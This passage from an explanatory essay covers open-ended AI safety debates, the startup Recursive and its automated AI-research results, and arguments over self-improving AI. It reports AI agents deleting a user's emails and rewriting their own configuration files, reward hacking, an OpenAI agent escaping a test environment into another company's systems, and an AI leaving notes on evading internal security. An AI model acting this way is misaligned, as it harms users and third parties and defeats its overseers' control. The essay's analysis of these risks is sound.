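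Past attempts to steer evolution have had mixed results. Breeders produced tame foxes in about 30 generations, but cane toads released in Australia to control a pest caused ecological havoc and had no effect on the pest. Ecoffet and colleagues therefore make few firm recommendations and mostly propose experiments. In one, researchers would pause an open-ended search, make several copies, and let each continue with different random choices. If the copies produced similar results, that would suggest such systems are more predictable than they look.

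*Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents* (Sheth, Wehner and colleagues, 2025) goes further and argues that unpredictability follows from the novelty condition in the definition of open-endedness. If a system will always go on to produce artifacts that are harder to predict, passing a safety test today gives little evidence about what it will produce next year.

This is a good argument against relying on a single test before release, but it doesn't show that the system is dangerous. AlphaGo's moves surprised champions, but everyone knew it could only place stones on a board. Whether surprises are harmful depends on what the system can do. Sheth and colleagues accept part of this point, saying that novelty and learnability alone don't imply a drift away from human values.

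The learnability condition also helps overseers somewhat, because an observer who keeps watching gets better at predicting what comes next. But the predictions may never become accurate. A student who has read all of a lab's papers may still find an unfamiliar idea in the next one, and that idea could be dangerous.

Sheth and colleagues also cite reported incidents with OpenClaw, a system of AI agents that act on a user's behalf. When one agent condensed its working memory, it lost an instruction to ask for confirmation and began deleting the user's emails. Another scheduled a nightly job that added new instructions to its own configuration file, and nobody noticed the change in its behaviour for two weeks. Neither agent was fully open-ended, and the first incident looks like an ordinary memory failure. The second is more relevant because an agent that rewrites its own instructions can become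 different from the version its developers tested.

Sheth and colleagues' remedies include monitors that keep learning alongside the system, limits on how much each artifact may differ from the last, and testing that continues for as long as the system runs. These measures would slow the system down or make it less inventive. The researchers claim that speed, novelty and safety always trade off against one another, but they argue this from the nature of open-ended search and don't measure it.

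They call work like Rainbow Teaming "an important positive case", and they want people to use similar methods on open-ended systems. But they object that a fixed model is much easier to test than a system that keeps changing. Rainbow Teaming's results somewhat support this. Retraining nearly eliminated the faults that the first search had found, but a new search soon found others.

### What Rocktäschel and his colleagues concede

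Hughes and colleagues agree with much of this in their 2024 position paper. They write that open-ended systems are "increasingly unpredictable by design", and that nobody should try to build a powerful one until its safety problems have solutions. They worry about discoveries that can be used for harm and about agents that pursue the wrong goals once they act in the real world. They also warn that the combination of people and AI could fail in unexpected ways even if every part were safe.

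Hughes and colleagues mainly propose ways to keep people informed and involved. AI could help explain how other AI systems work, and developers could build open-ended systems designed to teach their human observers. People could also steer the search directly, and the system could alert them to unexpected and possibly important results. For unforeseen problems, the group wants safety measures that adapt and get stronger with each failure, though this would work only for failures people can recover from.

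They also argue that safety and usefulness largely coincide. A system that people can't understand is no longer open-ended for them, so a developer who wants it to be useful to people has a reason to keep it understandable. But people can understand a discovery and still use it to do harm, and a company might keep running a system nobody understands if its products sell.

Hughes and colleagues still argue for pursuing open-ended AI. They think humanity will need open-ended discovery to manage the risks of superhuman AI, just as societies have developed norms and institutions to govern increasingly capable people. This works only if the search finds solutions before the worst dangers arrive. The search must also be directed towards those solutions, and they concede that nobody yet knows how to direct an open-ended system effectively while keeping it open-ended. Ecoffet and colleagues had run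 into the same problem four years earlier without solving it.

### His own statements on risk

In his solo work, Rocktäschel has tended to emphasise what AI could achieve. In the abstract of his Cambridge talk *Open-Endedness and General Intelligence*, Rocktäschel (2024) describes the aim as an AI that can "endlessly improve and expand its capabilities". The talk also covered agents that set their own goals, which is much of what worries the critics.

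His popular book, *Artificial Intelligence: 10 Things You Should Know*, came out in September 2024. Its publisher, Hachette, describes superhuman AI as attainable. In a passage that readers have posted on Goodreads, he writes that some safety challenges "might not have a technical solution" because they are moral dilemmas that arise when AI takes actions in the world. This seems right, and it implies a limit to his own methods. Red teaming can show that a model gives medical advice it shouldn't, but not whose interests should come first when two patients need the same treatment.

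Goodreads reviewers disagree about how well Rocktäschel's book *Artificial Intelligence* covers risk. One enjoyed the moral dilemmas in the final chapter, another wanted more on safety, and a third called him a cheerleader for the technology.

He gave two long interviews that October. According to the programme notes, Machine Learning Street Talk's *Open-Ended AI* (2024) covered Rainbow Teaming, attacks on AI systems and whether people can understand what AI does, and TWIML AI's *Is Artificial Superintelligence Imminent?* (2024) covered how attainable superintelligence is. Neither the notes nor the posted passages from the book include an estimate of how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe or a position on regulation, so it isn't clear whether he has stated either publicly.

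## Recursive, and the dispute over AI that improves itself

Rocktäschel was promoted to director and principal scientist at Google DeepMind in November 2024, according to his CV. He had left by April 2026, when Pratty described him as a former DeepMind scientist and a founder of Recursive, also called Recursive Superintelligence. In a 2026 biography for London Tech Week, he lists recursive self-improvement among his research interests, along with general intelligence and open-endedness.

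In recursive self-improvement, AI improves AI, and the improved AI makes the next round of improvements. The idea goes back at least to 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good reasoned that designing machines is itself intellectual work (quoted in Salvaggio, 2026, *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*). A machine that was better than people at all such work could therefore design better machines, which would lead to an "intelligence explosion".

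Recursive combines this idea with open-endedness. Its founders want an AI that poses its own research questions, answers them and builds on what it finds.

### The company

Richard Socher, formerly chief scientist at the software company Salesforce, is Recursive's chief executive. His seven co-founders are Rocktäschel, Jeff Clune, Josh Tobin, Tim Shi, Yuandong Tian, Caiming Xiong and Alexey Dosovitskiy, according to *Recursive Superintelligence*, a page by GV, one of the company's investors. Clune, an open-endedness researcher, co-wrote the 2020 warning about the tension between creativity and control. Tobin and Shi had worked at OpenAI and Tian at Meta, according to The Star's *Notable researchers join US$4bil effort to build self-improving AI* (2026). Ricursive Intelligence is a separate company with a similar name, aim and valuation.

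Recursive probably dates from December 2025. Pratty said it was incorporated four months before 20 April 2026, and Axios' *Models that improve on their own are AI's next big thing* reported that in January Socher was already talking about having started a company. The Star called it six months old in mid-May, which would mean November. Founders often work together before they register a company, so both dates could be right.

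The reported valuations of Recursive differ only because one excludes the new investment. In April, The Decoder's *Self-improving AI startup Recursive Superintelligence pulls in $500 million* gave a valuation of $4 billion before the investment. When Recursive launched publicly in May, it had raised $650 million, which brought the valuation to $4.65 billion. GV, Google's venture capital arm, and Greycroft led the round, and the chipmakers Nvidia and AMD took part. Tech.eu's *Recursive Superintelligence emerges from stealth with $650M raise* reported that the company had fewer than 30 staff, so the valuation came to more than $150 million per employee.

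On 28 July 2026, Amazon (2026) announced a $410 million cloud computing contract for Recursive to run its research system on Amazon Web Services over several years. If Recursive is paying, as is usual, it has committed the equivalent of nearly two-thirds of the money it raised.

Recursive also has well-funded rivals. Huxiu's *RSI赛道半年吸金超30亿美元* (2026) counted more than $3 billion invested in self-improving AI in the six months to October. The recipients included Ineffable Intelligence, whose founder David Silver led the work on AlphaGo, and Discovery Loop, co-founded by Google's former chief scientist Jeff Dean.

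### Lem's information barrier

Rocktäschel's argument for the company draws on the Polish science-fiction writer Stanisław Lem, according to The Decoder's *AI startup Recursive emerges from stealth with $650 million*. Lem described an "information barrier", the point where knowledge grows so fast that people can no longer keep up with it or put it together. Recursive wants to get past this barrier by automating the whole scientific method, starting with AI research.

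Socher (2026) gave a longer version in *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research*, a talk that used some of Rocktäschel's slides. As science splits into more subfields, fewer people work on each one. The number of researchers can't keep growing as fast as the number of questions, so discovery will eventually slow unless machines do more of it.

This is a reasonable argument for automating science, but not for starting with AI research or taking people out of the process. The reason for starting with AI is mostly practical. As Socher puts it, "AI is code, and AI can code". An AI system can run many experiments on other AI systems without a physical laboratory, and its discoveries might make it better at the next experiment.

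Recursive also argues on its homepage that automated methods have tended to replace hand-designed ones as computing power and data have grown. This is nearly the opposite of Rocktäschel's early position on prior knowledge.

The Lem argument also implies, awkwardly, that a machine making discoveries faster will get science past the barrier but leave people further behind, because they already can't absorb what other people discover. By the definition Rocktäschel helped write, the machine would also stop being open-ended for them.

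### The June results

Recursive published its first results on 11 June 2026. As Recursive's *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* (2026) explains, a person gives the system a target, such as a faster training run, and the system then repeats a loop:

1. It proposes an idea.
2. It writes the code and runs an experiment.
3. It checks whether the improvement is real.
4. It uses the result to choose the next experiment.

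The system runs many of these lines of research at once and combines the promising ones. The third step includes a check for lucky runs and for reward hacking, which means raising the score without doing what the test is meant to measure. For example, a program could appear faster by skipping a calculation that the test never checks.

| Benchmark | Task | Previous best | Recursive |
|---|---|---|---|
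| NanoChat | Train the best small language model possible in five minutes on one chip | 0.9372 bits per byte | 0.9109 bits per byte |
| NanoGPT speedrun | Train a small language model to a set standard as fast as possible | 79.7 seconds | 77.5 seconds |
| SOL-ExecBench | Speed up 235 small programs that run on graphics chips | 0.699 | 0.754 |

Bits per byte measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen, so lower is better. On SOL-ExecBench, a score of 1 is the estimated limit of the hardware, so Recursive closed about 18% of the remaining gap. It improved the results on the other two tests by about 3% each.

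The NanoChat comparison is the most informative because Recursive described it in the most detail. The previous record belonged to autoresearch@home, a public project in which dozens of people and hundreds of their AI agents worked on the same problem. Recursive removed some minor reward hacks from the project's best solution and tested it with ten random seeds to get the 0.9372 figure. Recursive's own system started from the same code as the original challenge, and Socher said it took little more than a day or two.

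One of the biggest gains came from giving the small model a better memory for short sequences of text. Socher described tables for pairs and triples of neighbouring pieces of text, which the model learned to use when they helped. He called these ideas novel. The system may well have combined them in a new way, but Facebook's fastText was already using tables of this general kind for word sequences in 2016.

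Recursive is fairly open about this problem. In a second NanoChat test, its system started from a much weaker model and improved it from 1.059 to 0.9344 bits per byte, slightly better than the public project's best. The company warned that this doesn't prove the system rediscovered everything, because its language models may already have learned many public techniques. Beating two years of human work by a few seconds is impressive, but it doesn't show that the system could have done that work from scratch.

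It also helped that Recursive picked test problems with clear scores, quick experiments and little random variation, where it could make cheating harder. Much of AI research isn't like that. Training a frontier model can take months, and there is no agreed score for whether a model will stay honest in a situation nobody has tested.

Socher said Recursive had worked with Nvidia to check the SOL-ExecBench programs for reward hacks. Nvidia knows its chips better than anyone, but it is also an investor in Recursive. Recursive released code and other material from the experiments so that outsiders could examine them. Huxiu seems to have overlooked this when it said in October that Recursive had shown no verifiable results, though it was right that no company had closed the full self-improvement loop.

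The June system improved other programs but not itself, and Socher himself told the audience that the work was "not actual RSI" (recursive self-improvement). By his definition, a truly self-improving AI would recognise its own shortcomings, have access to everything from its initial training to the software around it, and use that access to build its next version.

In Amazon's announcement, Socher said Recursive's advantage "will compound" as its research loops run autonomously. Whether it does depends on how much each round helps the next. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the first round improves a system by 10 points. If every later round gains 0.8 times as much as the one before, the total gain will never exceed 50 points. If every round gains 1.2 times as much, the total grows without limit. The June results don't show which case applies, because they include no round in which an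 improved system improved itself again. Socher acknowledged in the talk that most exponential growth eventually flattens out.

### Outside evidence on automated research

Schlak (2026), in *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go “Foom”?*, interviewed Zitong Yang, who had written a PhD thesis on self-improving AI at Stanford and was about to join OpenAI. Yang thinks self-improvement still depends on people to decide which part of an AI system to improve. He considers verification the main gap, since an AI that can't tell whether its work is good may get stuck after the first loop. It might also keep a change that made it worse and build on it. Schlak gives the example of Anthropic, whose developers use AI to write more than 80% of their code but still check it line by line, because the AI too often invents something that doesn't work.

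Other evidence is more favourable to Recursive. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, describes AI agents at Anthropic that proposed ideas and ran experiments on an open safety problem: how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. The problem is a stand-in for people supervising an AI more capable than they are. The agents outperformed human researchers. Like Recursive's benchmarks, the problem was well defined, and agents could try an idea, see how it did and try again.

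The most striking evidence concerns Anthropic as a whole, where METR, which evaluates AI models, spent three months (Patel, 2026, *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*). In November 2026 METR estimated that Anthropic's models had made about as much progress in one year as they would have made in two at the earlier pace. Salvaggio reports that METR attributed 80% of the acceleration to the company's use of AI, though "with substantial uncertainty". Taken literally, those figures mean that Anthropic would have sped up by about 20% without AI's help, instead of 100%.

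Outsiders can't fully check that estimate. Salvaggio notes that Anthropic redacted what METR considered its most useful evidence, on the grounds that it might help competitors. In *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement*, invertedpassion (2026) points out that Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, which gave it a reason to want its progress to look fast.

METR's estimate is compatible with Yang's view that self-improvement still depends on people. A team can work twice as fast with assistants that write code and run experiments, even if people still come up with most of the important ideas.

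Google DeepMind, Rocktäschel's former employer, describes its progress in similar terms. Its Koray Kavukcuoglu told the Financial Times that recursive self-improvement was a major reason for the quality and rapid release of the Gemini 4 models, according to Faisal (2026), in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*. He meant that AI helps researchers design, train and debug its successors, and said people would keep overseeing the process. That isn't recursive self-improvement by Socher's stricter definition either. Even so, Recursive is competing with much larger companies that already use AI to speed up their own research.

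Forecasts for self-improving AI vary widely. In July 2026 Clune put the chance at around 10% within two years and 50% within five. Patel, a podcaster who used to expect superintelligence to take most of a decade, wrote in November that AI could match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, or possibly months. Patel's argument relies partly on AI's rapid progress in fields like mathematics, where answers can be checked. If Yang is right about verification, that progress may be a poor guide to the parts of AI research where good results are hard to tell from bad ones.

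### Whether to build it now

Recursive promises on its homepage that "we will prioritize safety" and that it will maximise the benefits of its system while reducing the risks. Clune gives the fullest defence of the work in *Why I work on self-improving AI despite the risks*. He says he has lost sleep over the dangers, and he cites his own earlier papers on the risks of open-ended algorithms. He gives three reasons for going ahead, though Rocktäschel may weigh things differently.

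Clune's first reason is that superintelligence could cure diseases, end poverty and repair the environment, and he thinks these benefits outweigh the risks. This is a serious argument, because people would die during a delay from diseases AI might have cured. But it supports building superintelligence at some point more than it supports building it now. If waiting five years made a catastrophe much less likely, someone who cared about the same benefits could prefer to wait. The choice depends on how much a delay would reduce the risk, which Clune doesn't estimate.

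His second reason is that somebody will build self-improving AI anyway, so people who care about safety should be involved. This argument is strongest if his involvement makes the technology safer without making it arrive much sooner. A company with $650 million and several of the field's leading researchers could easily make it safer and also make it arrive much sooner. Even if self-improving AI is inevitable, its arrival date isn't fixed, and a few extra years might be very useful to people working on safety.

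Clune's third reason is that open-ended search can itself make AI safer. He mentions Rainbow Teaming and methods that automatically discover what a model can do. Recursive would have to show that such tools can keep up with a model that keeps changing.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, reports that about 1,337 employees of AI companies signed a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The signatories include senior figures from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. They asked for the technical and political tools to control the pace, rather than an immediate halt.

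Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also called for pacing in September 2026. The position of Anthropic's leaders is in some tension with the company's conduct, since METR found it using AI to accelerate its own research. A company can reasonably want everyone to slow down together but be unwilling to slow down alone. Still, a newcomer like Recursive might suspect that the leading companies would gain the most from a slowdown.

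Recent incidents strengthen the case for caution. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that an AI agent had escaped a test environment and broken into another company's systems. Schlak also cites a Reuters report that one of OpenAI's AIs had left notes on how future versions could get around internal security. The Reuters report relies on unnamed sources, but the risk it describes is particularly relevant to Recursive, because Recursive's system keeps information from earlier experiments to guide later ones and could pass on a bad strategy in the same way as a useful discovery.

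Recursive's public statements don't explain how it would prevent this. Neither its homepage nor Clune's essay sets a capability level at which work would pause, describes tests a system must pass before it may change itself, or commits the company to outside inspection. Clune writes that Recursive will increase its safety efforts "as needed" as the technology becomes more powerful, which leaves the timing up to the company. Schlak also found the founders guarded about their methods.

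Some secrecy is understandable in a company with many competitors, but it makes the promise to prioritise safety hard to check. The problem isn't unique to Recursive. According to Axios, a report by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology found that policymakers lack reliable information about how far companies have automated AI research and depend too much on what the companies volunteer. METR's time at Anthropic suggests a partial remedy. Even with the redactions, it gave outsiders an estimate of how much AI was speeding up the company's research, made by people who had seen unpublished evidence inside the company.
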